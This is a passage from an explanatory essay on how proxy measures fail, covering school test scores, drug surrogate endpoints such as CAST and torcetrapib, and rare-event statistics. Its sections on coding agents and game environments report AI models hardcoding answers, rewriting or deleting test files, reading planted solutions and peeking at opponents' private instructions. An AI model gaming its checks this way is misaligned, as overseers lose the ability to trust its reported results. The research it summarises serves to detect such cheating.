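NAEP could expose a distortion in TAAS only if the distortion did not also affect NAEP. Klein and colleagues warn that even the modest NAEP gains in Texas may be somewhat too high. They cite evidence from Haney that Texas was excluding more pupils with disabilities from NAEP while the country overall was excluding fewer, and that more Texas pupils were dropping out or repeating a year.

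To see how this works, imagine 100 fourth graders whose average score is 50. The weakest 10 average 20. If the school makes those 10 repeat third grade, the remaining 90 average 53.3, a gain of 3.3 points although no pupil has learned anything more. The gain appears on any test that the school gives to fourth graders, however secret its questions are, so all of it belongs to *s*. (In later years the effect is smaller, because the pupils who repeated reach fourth grade too, after an extra year of teaching.)

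A current dispute over Mississippi concerns the same mechanism. Pupils there who fail a reading test at the end of third grade have to repeat the year, and the state has climbed from 49th to ninth place in fourth-grade reading. Wainer, Grabovsky and Robinson argue that holding pupils back accounts for nearly all of the improvement, but The Argument's *A lot of people are way too eager to declare Mississippi a myth* disputes this. Camilli (2026), in *NEPC Review*, raises a different possibility, that heavy preparation for the third-grade test also influenced the state's NAEP results. If so, NAEP could share a distortion with the state's own test even though nobody prepares pupils for NAEP itself. Some of that preparation may also have taught children to read better. Comparing the state's gains on the two tests cannot settle either question, because pupil selection and transferable test practice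 can each raise both scores.

### Hidden test cases for coding agents

Software is a more controlled setting because researchers can hide a random part of a test and then read the program that passed it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, first released in November 2025 and revised in May 2026) is a benchmark that does this with coding agents, AI systems that write, edit and run programs. The goal is a program that solves the stated problem for every valid input, and the proxy is whether the program passes the test cases the agent can see.

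Gabor and colleagues took 154 problems rated hard in the LiveCodeBench collection. For each problem, an agent had ten minutes to work in a folder containing the problem, a blank solution file, a file of test cases with their expected answers, and a script that ran the tests. It could read and edit all four. The researchers removed a random 30 per cent of the test cases, up to 10, without telling the agent. The agents were OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 2.5 Pro, all 2025 models.

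An agent in this folder can pass without solving the problem by writing the expected answers into its program (*hardcoding*), having the program look them up in the test file, or altering the testing script. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Gabor and colleagues put *heuristic* solutions, which follow a structured rule that works for many inputs but not all, in a separate category. One program by Claude tried every possibility for small inputs and returned 0 for all large ones.

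Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning their test cases rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The table covers the other 145 and combines the three agents' results. The counts follow from the percentages Gabor and colleagues give for each agent.

| Type of submission | Passed visible and hidden cases | Passed visible, failed a hidden case | Failed a visible case |
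|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Heuristic solution | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Hardcoded answers | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered testing script | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deleted test files | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Some honest programs failed the holdout, and some heuristic ones passed it. Nine programs passed the visible cases but failed at least one hidden case. Four of these were honest attempts that each failed only one hidden case. Three used a method that was too slow, and one overlooked an unusual input. Six heuristic programs passed the visible cases, and three of them, all by Claude, also passed every hidden case.

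Gabor and colleagues attribute those three misses to a poor distribution of test cases in LiveCodeBench (*s* in the notation used for the exams). They drew the visible and hidden cases from the same pool, so if few inputs in the pool break a shortcut, both sets will usually contain few of them. A shortcut that gives the right answer on 95 per cent of the pool passes all ten hidden cases about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 10). If no case in the pool breaks the shortcut, it passes no matter how many cases the tester hides.

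Hardcoding is different because it depends on the particular cases the agent has seen. On the unambiguous problems, no program with hardcoded answers passed the hidden cases, and Gabor and colleagues suggest using hidden tests as a low-effort first filter for this kind of cheating. But only four programs in the table contain hardcoded answers, and two of those had already failed the visible cases, so only two tested whether the holdout catches hardcoding that the visible cases miss. The better reason to trust the result is that answers memorised for one set of inputs are normally useless on another.

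Even that reasoning has exceptions. On the nine ambiguous problems, where hacking was much more common, each agent produced one submission that passed every hidden case but that Gabor and colleagues classed as reward hacking. For example, an agent can write a generally sound program and add a special case to return a wrong answer that the tests require.

### Holdouts compared with other detectors

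Gabor and colleagues compared the hidden tests with two other automatic checks, one of which flagged any change to the test files. It caught Gemini altering the testing script on one problem, which the hidden tests could not reveal because the submitted program was correct. It also flagged Gemini for deleting test files after its programs had passed, apparently as routine cleanup. The holdout passed all six cases, which is the correct result if people want only a working program but a failure if they also want an agent that leaves the tests alone.

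The other check was an LLM judge, a language model that reads the problem and the submitted program and classifies the approach. On unambiguous problems, GPT-5 as the judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case. Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests added very little to what a good judge found. A judge has an advantage on heuristic solutions because it can detect from the code that a program returns 0 for all large inputs, even if no test case has a large input with a different answer.

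However, people reviewed only 27 problems for this comparison, chosen mainly because some automatic check had flagged them, and confirmed 12 cases of reward hacking among the submissions by Codex and Claude. They looked at a sample of the unflagged submissions but assumed that the rest were legitimate. A hack that got past the judges, the hidden tests and the file check would therefore be counted in the table among the 258 legitimate passes, so "no known misses" covers only cases that at least one detector found. Gabor and colleagues think it unlikely that many hacks escaped detection.

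Judges may also do worse in other settings. GPT-5 missed two cases on the ambiguous problems, both involving an incorrect test that the judges had not been shown. Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers have had less success with judges, and expect cheating to be harder to recognise in large codebases than in short contest programs. They later tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but dropped the hidden tests and used only a judge for the initial screening. They therefore measured the holdout's errors only for the three older agents.

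### When failing the holdout is not proof of a bypass

The four honest programs that failed a hidden case are an example of a wider problem. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, March 2026) studied reward hacking in two settings, one where a gap proves that hacking happened and one where a gap doesn't prove it.

The main task in Khalifa and colleagues' study is an arithmetic game. A language model is given some numbers and a target, and must write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It returns two files, one with its answer and one with the code that checks the answer. The proxy is whether the returned check passes. Khalifa and colleagues also apply the original check to the original numbers, but the model gets no reward for passing it. In one example the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target was 57. One model rewrote the check so that it always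 passed, and another changed the target to 175, which it could reach.

Arithmetic makes the second measure exact, so *s* and *v* are both zero and the gap equals *u*. If the two measures disagree, the model must have tampered with the files' numbers, target or check. The gap can be very large. Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 15,600 worked examples, of which about 1.2 per cent contained cheating. They then rewarded it for passing the proxy, and in the final evaluation it cheated on 96 per cent of the problems.

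Few real goals can be computed like this, so Khalifa and colleagues then moved to ordinary programming problems with up to three visible tests each and the rest hidden. Here they decided not to count a program as hacking just because it passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. Two programs by their trained models show why:

- One was supposed to square or cube the numbers at certain positions in a list and then add up the whole list. It returned 6 for the list 1, 2, 3 and 14 for the list 1, 4, 9, as the two visible tests required, and 0 for everything else.
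- The other was supposed to work out how long a series of attacks keeps a target poisoned. It used a general method with a mistake in the handling of attacks that overlap, and none of the visible tests contained an overlap.

Both programs have a gap between their visible and hidden test results, but the first got its score by copying from the tests, while the second was a buggy attempt that happened to get easy cases. Such luck is a regressional error and is part of *u* in the equations, so even a clean estimate of *u* does not separate cheating from ordinary mistakes.

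To separate them, Khalifa and colleagues had another language model read each program along with the visible and hidden tests. Its agreement with human reviewers, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The final classification therefore depends on judgement about the code, as it did in EvilGenie. After one model was trained on the arithmetic game, the share of its passing solutions classified as hacking on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, rose from 4 to 41 per cent.

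Khalifa and colleagues leave out programs that fail the visible tests, arguing that a program without the reward has not successfully exploited anything. Gabor and colleagues object that this discards real attempts, such as the two hardcoded programs in the last column of the table. Failed attempts can be ignored when measuring how far current scores are inflated, but they should be counted when judging what a more capable agent might do, because they show that agents are already trying exploits that do not yet earn the reward.

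### Bypasses that produce the right answer

Some shortcuts leave no gap because they produce a correct result. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (*Hack-Verifiable Environments*, 2026) placed shortcuts of this kind in text-based games and recorded whether language models used them. In the word-guessing game Wordle, they left the answer in a file that the model could find. A model that reads the file and enters the word wins the game. A second scorer who looked only at the final guess would agree with the first, but both would be wrong if the goal was to measure how well the model deduces words. Roth and colleagues could detect the shortcut because they had planted it and could log every attempt to open the file.

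Their results also suggest that a clean record on one route is weak evidence about another. GPT-5.4 mini never read a planted solution, so a tester who checked only for that would have recorded a perfect pass, but it exploited planted bugs in the rules of the games in 40 per cent of its runs. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's private instructions in 60 per cent of runs and tried to alter what the opponent saw in about 6 per cent. Some of these actions may have been curiosity or accident, as Roth and colleagues acknowledge, and the number of runs per game was small.

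## What happened when drugs passed tests on a surrogate measure?

Doctors can eventually count deaths, so medicine has cases in which a treatment passed tests on a surrogate measure and researchers later measured the goal itself.

The proxy here is a *surrogate endpoint*, a marker that researchers measure in place of how a patient feels, functions or survives. Blood pressure can stand in for strokes, and tumour shrinkage for survival. The marker is meant to lie on the path from the drug (the lever) to the patient's health (the goal), and a bypass is a path between them that avoids the marker. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) report in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* that between 17 and 78 per cent of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition. Markers usually change sooner than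 death rates, which makes trials shorter, smaller and cheaper. But small, short trials provide little information about harms, so a bypass that kills patients is harder to notice.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have premature beats, which are extra heartbeats that start too early in the heart's lower chambers. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) cites evidence that patients with more than ten an hour had a fourfold higher death rate, and that a weakly pumping heart did not fully explain the association. About half of the deaths in the year after a heart attack are sudden. Doctors presumed that a disturbed rhythm caused these sudden deaths, so a drug that suppressed premature beats seemed likely to save lives.

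The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed premature heartbeats. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both for more serious rhythm disorders, but doctors also prescribed them widely for premature beats that looked harmless. In 1989 the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

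Earlier trials had already given reasons for doubt. Antiarrhythmic drugs other than beta-blockers had shown no significant benefit after a heart attack, and the benefit of beta-blockers might come from their many other actions. But most of these trials were small and had not selected patients with frequent premature beats, according to the main trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. A pilot study of 500 patients ended in 1986 with encouraging results, but it was too small to show an effect on mortality. Assuming five equal groups of 100, the death rates later found in the main trial would have meant about 3 deaths in the placebo group and 8 in a drug group, a difference that could easily be chance.

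The main trial, CAST, began in 1987. Patients first took a study drug openly while doctors adjusted the dose and recorded their heartbeats. By March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase, and the drugs had suppressed premature beats in 1,727 of them. Only those patients went on to the randomised comparison with placebo, so the drugs had passed the surrogate test in every patient compared.

In their *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators announced that they had stopped both encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The relative risk of death was 2.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The final count by Echt and colleagues was as follows:

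| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The drugs caused roughly 5 extra deaths per 100 patients in under a year. Non-fatal events, including heart attacks and fainting, were about equally common in the two groups, so watching for milder side effects would not have revealed the danger.

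The FDA and the manufacturers urged doctors to stop using the drugs for these milder disorders. A third drug in the trial, moricizine, had shown no significant excess of deaths by then, but Maloney warned that a difference might still appear with more patients and longer follow-up. The investigators continued with moricizine alone, and in 1991 they stopped that trial too, because of excess deaths in the first 14 days of treatment. CAST could not have compared such early deaths with those on placebo, because every patient took a drug during its opening phase. The longer phase of the moricizine trial showed no benefit, with 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from disturbed rhythm on moricizine and 42 on placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010).

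Echt and colleagues did not know how encainide and flecainide had killed patients. Later work suggests that the drugs are most dangerous during ischaemia, when heart muscle is short of blood. Flecainide slows electrical signals in the heart, and in ischaemic muscle this can let a signal circle back and re-excite tissue it has already passed, which can start a lethal rhythm (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 2026). According to *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, a review of flecainide, the drug disturbed the heart rhythm of dogs with acute ischaemia at concentrations about 20 times lower than in dogs with healed heart attacks. Results from CAST's patients are consistent with this. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* gives the drugs' relative risk as 8.7 after a non-Q-wave heart attack, a type associated with continuing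 ischaemia, and 1.7 after a Q-wave heart attack.

The drug therefore probably caused fatal rhythms by slowing signals in ischaemic muscle, a pathway the earlier tests had not measured. A portable heart monitor counts premature beats, but unless the patient happens to become ischaemic while wearing it, the recording does not show how the drugged heart will behave when its blood supply fails.

A failed test also has limited coverage. Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors have applied CAST's result too broadly, to patients quite unlike those in the trial, such as people with stable heart disease and no ischaemia. They consider the evidence for using flecainide in such patients encouraging but too weak to change practice.

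### Torcetrapib

The surrogate measure for the drug torcetrapib was cholesterol. The risk of cardiovascular disease is lower in people with more high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol and higher in people with more low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol. Torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. In *Effect of torcetrapib on the progression of coronary atherosclerosis*, Nissen, Tardif and Nicholls (2007) noted that the drug raises HDL cholesterol but that the functional effects of raising it this way were uncertain.

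Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, randomly assigned 15,067 patients to torcetrapib plus atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, or to atorvastatin alone. After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL cholesterol had risen by 72.1 per cent and their LDL cholesterol had fallen by 24.9 per cent, both large improvements in markers of heart risk.

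Patients on torcetrapib nevertheless had cardiovascular events at 1.25 times the rate of the comparison group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44) and died at 1.58 times the rate (1.14 to 2.19). Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) reported 82 deaths on torcetrapib against 51 in the comparison group, which may be an interim count. The sponsor had planned an average follow-up of 4.5 years, but the trial ended after a median of 550 days, as NEJM Clinician reported. Imaging studies run alongside the trial found that torcetrapib had no effect on plaque in the coronary arteries. If those results had come first, they would have cast doubt on the benefit of the cholesterol changes, but they would not have shown that the drug was killing people.

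Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, lowered blood potassium and raised blood sodium. This pattern suggested excess aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys keep sodium and shed potassium, and a later analysis of patients' plasma confirmed that aldosterone had risen (*The off-target effects of torcetrapib*). The drug thus had a second route to the heart and blood vessels that did not involve cholesterol, so cholesterol tests could not have detected it in any number of patients.

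It is less clear how many of the deaths happened this way. The trial's investigators expected the rise in blood pressure to explain some of them, but patients whose pressure rose more died less often, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). However, Barter and colleagues found a higher risk of death among torcetrapib patients whose potassium had fallen by more than the median. Neither comparison is strong evidence. Patients were randomly assigned to take the drug, but not to have larger changes in blood pressure or potassium, so those who had them may have differed in health to begin with.

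Barter and colleagues concluded that they could not rule out harm from blocking CETP itself. Rader (2007), commenting on the trial, thought that the aldosterone and blood pressure effects had probably contributed to the cardiovascular risk. If aldosterone was responsible, a CETP inhibitor that did not affect it might still help patients, but if blocking CETP is harmful, every CETP inhibitor is suspect.

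### The Prentice criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test for surrogates. By his definition, a marker is a valid surrogate if a test of whether treatment affects the marker is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, give his main condition, which for deaths is

λ(*t* | *S*, *Z*) = λ(*t* | *S*)

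where λ is the death rate at time *t*, *S* is the patient's marker up to that time and *Z* is the treatment. Among patients with the same marker values, those on the drug and those on placebo must die at the same rate. The marker must also predict death, since otherwise a useless marker could satisfy the equation for a useless drug.

In practice, researchers look for four results, which Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, list:

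- the treatment affects the marker;
- the treatment affects the outcome;
- the marker affects the outcome;
- the marker accounts for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome.

The second item is awkward because detecting an effect on survival takes the long trial that the surrogate was supposed to replace. Researchers usually check the last item by adding the marker to a regression, as in the teaching example. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) points out that unmeasured shared causes can bias the result of this method even in a randomised trial.

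An imaginary infection shows how a marker can satisfy the criterion without causing anything. The infection causes both fever and death, and the fever itself is harmless. An antibiotic cures the infection in some patients, while a fever tablet lowers temperature and does nothing else. With 100 patients in each group, the results are:

| Treatment | With fever | Deaths among them | Without fever | Deaths among them | All deaths |
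|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 60 | 18 | 40 | 2 | 20 |
| Antibiotic | 20 | 6 | 80 | 4 | 10 |
| Fever tablet | 20 | 6 | 80 | 14 | 20 |

Suppose that in a trial of an antibiotic, 30 per cent of feverish patients and 5 per cent of the others die, with or without the drug. Fever then satisfies the Prentice criterion. A company could cite this trial to support a tablet that reduces fever as much as the antibiotic but saves nobody. Fever would fail the criterion in a trial of the tablet, but researchers would have to count deaths to find that out. Prentice's definition applies only to the treatments being compared, so a marker that passes for one drug may fail for another.

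### The surrogate paradox

The fever tablet improves the marker and leaves the outcome unchanged. In the *surrogate paradox*, the treatment makes the outcome worse, even though it improves the marker and a better marker is associated with a better outcome. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues use the arrhythmia drugs as their example and describe three conditions under which this can happen.

The most familiar cause of the paradox is a harmful direct effect that outweighs any benefit through the marker, which is the most likely explanation for the deaths in CAST. Confounding can also produce the paradox without any direct effect. Suppose that fever helps the body fight the infection. Patients with less fever would still be more likely to survive, because most of them have milder infections, but a tablet that lowers fever would cause deaths.

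The paradox can also arise when the drug improves the marker in one set of patients but the outcome depends on the marker in another. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half are type A and half are type B. A higher marker doesn't affect type A's risk of death, but each extra point cuts type B's risk by 2 percentage points. A drug raises the marker by 3 points in type A and lowers it by 1 point in type B.

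The marker rises by 1 point on average. Type A patients gain nothing from their 3-point rise, and the 500 type B patients suffer 10 extra deaths (500 × 0.02). The drug causes all 10 deaths by changing the marker, so a perfect mediation test would correctly find no direct effect on survival even though the drug is harmful. Researchers who can tell the types apart can avoid the mistake by analysing each type separately. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues propose calculating the risk of the paradox for different groups of patients, since a new trial may enrol a riskier mixture than earlier ones.

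### Surrogacy across many trials

Researchers can avoid some of these causal puzzles by asking how well a marker has predicted the results of past trials. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, distinguish *individual-level surrogacy*, where patients with a better marker do better, from *trial-level surrogacy*, where treatments with a larger effect on the marker also have a larger effect on the outcome. To check the latter, researchers collect many randomised trials, estimate the treatment's effect on the marker and on the outcome in each, and compare the pairs. The result is often expressed as *R*², the share of the variation in outcome effects that marker effects account for. Buyse and colleagues give these examples from cancer:

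| Setting | Marker and outcome | Trials (patients) | Trial-level *R*² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, treatment before surgery | Complete response; survival without a cancer event | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
| HER2-positive breast cancer, treatment after surgery | Survival without disease; overall survival | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1) |
| Advanced colorectal cancer, older trials | Survival without progression; overall survival | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 (0.88 to 1) |
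| Advanced colorectal cancer, later trials | Survival without progression; overall survival | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |

In the first row, the marker is a complete response, meaning pathologists find no remaining invasive cancer in the tissue removed at surgery. Patients with a complete response had less than half the rate of later cancer events or death (hazard ratio 0.44), so the marker is very informative about an individual patient's prognosis. But treatments that produced more complete responses did not reliably lead to longer event-free survival. Critics pointed out that the analysis included only 12 trials, which tested very different treatments in a mixture of tumour types. Buyse and colleagues accept the analysis's limitations, but deny that the association among individual patients can replace it.

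Doctors can also weaken the relationship between a marker and survival across trials by acting on the marker. If they give stronger treatment after surgery to patients without a complete response, those patients may live as long as the others. Survival is then the same with both drugs, although one produced fewer complete responses, even if a complete response helps patients live longer.

The case for trial-level surrogacy is mainly practical. In HER2-positive breast cancer, about 6 years pass before a fifth of patients have relapsed or died, and about 13 before a fifth have died. A trial that uses relapse as its endpoint could therefore produce results in about half the time, and effective drugs could reach patients years earlier. Researchers also don't have to list the possible bypass pathways. If some earlier drugs had unsuspected toxic effects, those effects are already part of their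 survival results and weaken the relationship with the marker. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues cite VanderWeele's conclusion that comparing many trials is the most effective way to assess the risk of the surrogate paradox.

Even a strong relationship between a drug's effect on a marker and its effect on survival leaves some risk of harm. Suppose that in past trials the gain in survival, in months, was half the improvement in the marker minus 1, with a standard deviation of 1 month around that line. A new drug that improves the marker by 4 points should add 1 month of life on average, but it has a 16 per cent chance of shortening life. That chance falls below 2.5 per cent only if the drug improves the marker by about 6 points or more. Weir and Taylor describe a similar calculation, the *surrogate threshold effect*, which gives the smallest effect on the marker that allows one to infer a benefit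 in the outcome.

Regulators sometimes accept less evidence than this. Under *accelerated approval*, the FDA can approve a drug because it improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict patients' long-term outcomes. The agency accepts complete response as such a surrogate in breast cancer, but requires evidence of long-term benefit before it grants full approval, so patients can take the drug before that benefit is established. Buyse and colleagues call the policy clinically tenable but ambiguous, because nobody has demonstrated trial-level surrogacy for complete response. The policy seems reasonable for patients who cannot wait for long-term results, provided that someone completes the later trial.

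The 16 per cent in the example is a fair estimate only if the new drug resembles the drugs in the earlier trials. Buyse and colleagues warn that a drug with a new mechanism may have quite different direct and indirect effects on survival. Torcetrapib, for example, lowered LDL cholesterol but also raised aldosterone. Trials of drugs that lowered LDL without raising aldosterone could have shown an excellent relationship between cholesterol and heart attacks, but that relationship would have provided no information about a drug that did both. More trials of the older drugs would have narrowed the interval around the prediction without making it any more relevant to torcetrapib.

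A validated marker can become less reliable even for familiar drugs. In the colorectal trials with an *R*² of 0.98, patients whose cancer progressed had only fluorouracil-based treatments available. In the later trials, *R*² was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better treatments after progression can weaken the link between the marker and survival.

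## How many clean trials does it take to rule out a rare bypass?

The drugs in CAST killed patients often enough for the harm to show up in a trial of about 1,500 people. Some bypasses are much rarer. If teachers alter answer sheets in 1 classroom in 1,000, even an inspector who always recognises altered sheets can visit many classrooms without finding any.

### The chance of finding nothing

Let *p* be the chance that a bypass occurs in any one trial, so that a trial is clean with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, meaning that one result doesn't change the chances in the next, the probability that all *n* of them are clean is

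(1 − *p*)ⁿ

This is the miss probability of a check that always recognises the bypass when it occurs. For three rates it works out as follows:

| Rate of the bypass | 300 trials | 1,000 trials | 3,000 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 37% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

An inspector who visits 1,000 classrooms at random has a 37 per cent chance of missing cheating that happens in 1 classroom in 1,000.

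The upper bound on the bypass rate *p* is the rate at which *n* clean trials in a row would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean trials, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the bypass occurs in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 trials.

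A rate of 1 in 1,000 still means 1,000 events in a million uses. To expect fewer than one event in a million uses, with the same confidence, the tester would need about 3 million clean trials.

The calculation also assumes that the check detects the bypass every time it occurs. If it detects only half of the cases, the tester needs twice as many trials, so the inspector would have to visit about 6,000 classrooms instead of 3,000. If the teacher reads out the answers and leaves the sheets alone, inspecting the sheets won't reveal it, however many the inspector checks.

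Dependence between trials can greatly reduce the effective number of trials. Suppose the inspector checks the sheets of 3,000 pupils from 120 classes of 25. If a teacher who cheats alters every sheet in the class, the inspector has run only 120 independent trials, and the upper bound is 1 class in 40.

The 3/*n* bound is too low when testers have seen some kinds of bypass and want to bound the rates of all the kinds they haven't seen. If there are 100 kinds, each occurring in 5 trials per 1,000, the chance of missing any given kind in 1,000 trials is only 0.7 per cent, but the chance of missing at least one is about 49 per cent. In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) correct for a known number of kinds *M* by replacing 3/*n* with ln(*M*/0.05)/*n*, which is about 7.6/*n* for 100 kinds.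 They also prove that if the number of kinds has no limit, no useful bound fixed in advance is valid in every case. Testers can still calculate a bound from the pattern of what they did see, provided that the rates of all the kinds add up to a finite total.

### Tests of average effects

Mediation and holdout tests often compare averages, and a rare action barely moves an average. Suppose an action adds 5 standard deviations to the proxy whenever it occurs. If it occurs at rate *p*, it raises the mean by 5*p* standard deviations, which is 0.05 for one case in 100 and 0.005 for one in 1,000.

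To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of *δ* standard deviations at the 5 per cent significance level, a trial with two equal arms needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *δ*² ≈ 15.7/*δ*²

cases in each arm. (The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent.) With *δ* = 5*p*, the requirement is about 0.63/*p*². The table compares it with the 3/*p* cases needed by a check that recognises the action when it occurs.

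| Rate of the action | Comparing averages, cases per arm | Recognising the action, cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6,300 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 630,000 | 3,000 |

The numbers in the right-hand column give a 95 per cent chance of detection. For an 80 per cent chance, about 160 cases would be enough at the higher rate and about 1,600 at the lower. The averages column leaves out the extra variance from the rare actions. Including it would raise 6,300 to about 7,100 at the higher rate and make almost no difference at the lower.

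The gap widens because the noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases. If the action becomes ten times rarer, it shifts the mean by a tenth as much, so the tester needs a hundred times as many cases to detect the shift. A check that detects single actions needs only ten times as many.

A tester can sometimes detect the action without knowing what it is. If scores otherwise follow a normal distribution, only about 3 in 100,000 honest scores lie more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, but 84 per cent of scores that the action raises by 5 standard deviations do. Investigating every score above that threshold would therefore catch most of these actions and few honest scores. But this works only when the gain is large compared with ordinary variation, and real scores often have more extreme values than a normal distribution.

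### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

A clean result should reduce a tester's belief in a bypass to the extent that the bypass would have made such a result less likely. The *likelihood ratio* measures this. If the check never raises false alarms, the result is certain when there is no bypass, so the ratio is

P(clean | bypass at rate *p*) / P(clean | no bypass) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds of a bypass by this ratio gives the odds after the test. Suppose a tester initially thinks a bypass with a rate of 1 in 1,000 is as likely as no bypass. After 1,000 clean trials, the ratio is 0.37 and the probability of a bypass falls from 50 to 27 per cent. After 3,000, it falls to about 5 per cent. If the suspected rate is 1 in 100,000, however, 3,000 clean trials reduce the probability only from 50 to 49 per cent.

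Clean trials are therefore evidence against a bypass whenever the check had some chance of detecting it. The evidence is strong if *np*, the number of events the tester would expect to see if the bypass existed, is well above 1, and negligible if *np* is far below 1. The conclusion also depends on how probable the tester thought a bypass was before the trials. If teachers have such strong incentives to cheat that the tester starts at 90 per cent, 3,000 clean trials for a 1-in-1,000 bypass still leave the probability at about 31 per cent.

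### Clean results from red-team evaluations

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output from an AI model. Since few people expect a harm rate of exactly zero, Kaur compares a given rate with half that rate. AdvBench, a widely used collection, has 520 harmful prompts. If none of them produces harmful output, the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 200 fall by a factor of about 14. The same result only slightly lowers the odds of 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 (the likelihood ratio is 0.77), so it does very little to distinguish those two rates.

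To reduce the odds tenfold, an evaluator needs 458 clean prompts for a harm rate of 1 in 100, 4,602 for 1 in 1,000 and 46,049 for 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight collections that Kaur reviews has 2,100 prompts. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough to test for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Kaur works for APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company. The main figures are arithmetically correct, but two of the conclusions need qualifying. Kaur says that above a certain harm rate, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. This holds only when comparing a rate with a fraction of that rate. With 520 prompts, an evaluator should expect about 5 failures at a rate of 1 in 100 and between 2 and 3 at half that rate, so one failure also favours the lower rate. But one reproduced failure refutes the claim that no bypass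 exists.

Kaur also says that clean results provide almost no evidence about whether a model is capable of a harmful output at all, however many prompts the evaluator uses. That is true only while *np* is far below 1. If a capable model would produce the output for 1 prompt in 1,000, then 3,000 clean prompts reduce the odds of that capability by a factor of 20.

The sample sizes assume independent prompts, but benchmarks often contain many variants of one template. A standard correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 880 independent ones. The evaluator must also draw the prompts from the distribution that users will produce, and nobody can draw such a sample of a strong optimizer's actions.

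### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers reached the same limit with aircraft computers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for one failure to 114 years, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

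A requirement of one failure per billion hours is less extravagant than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many other critical systems, which add to the risk.

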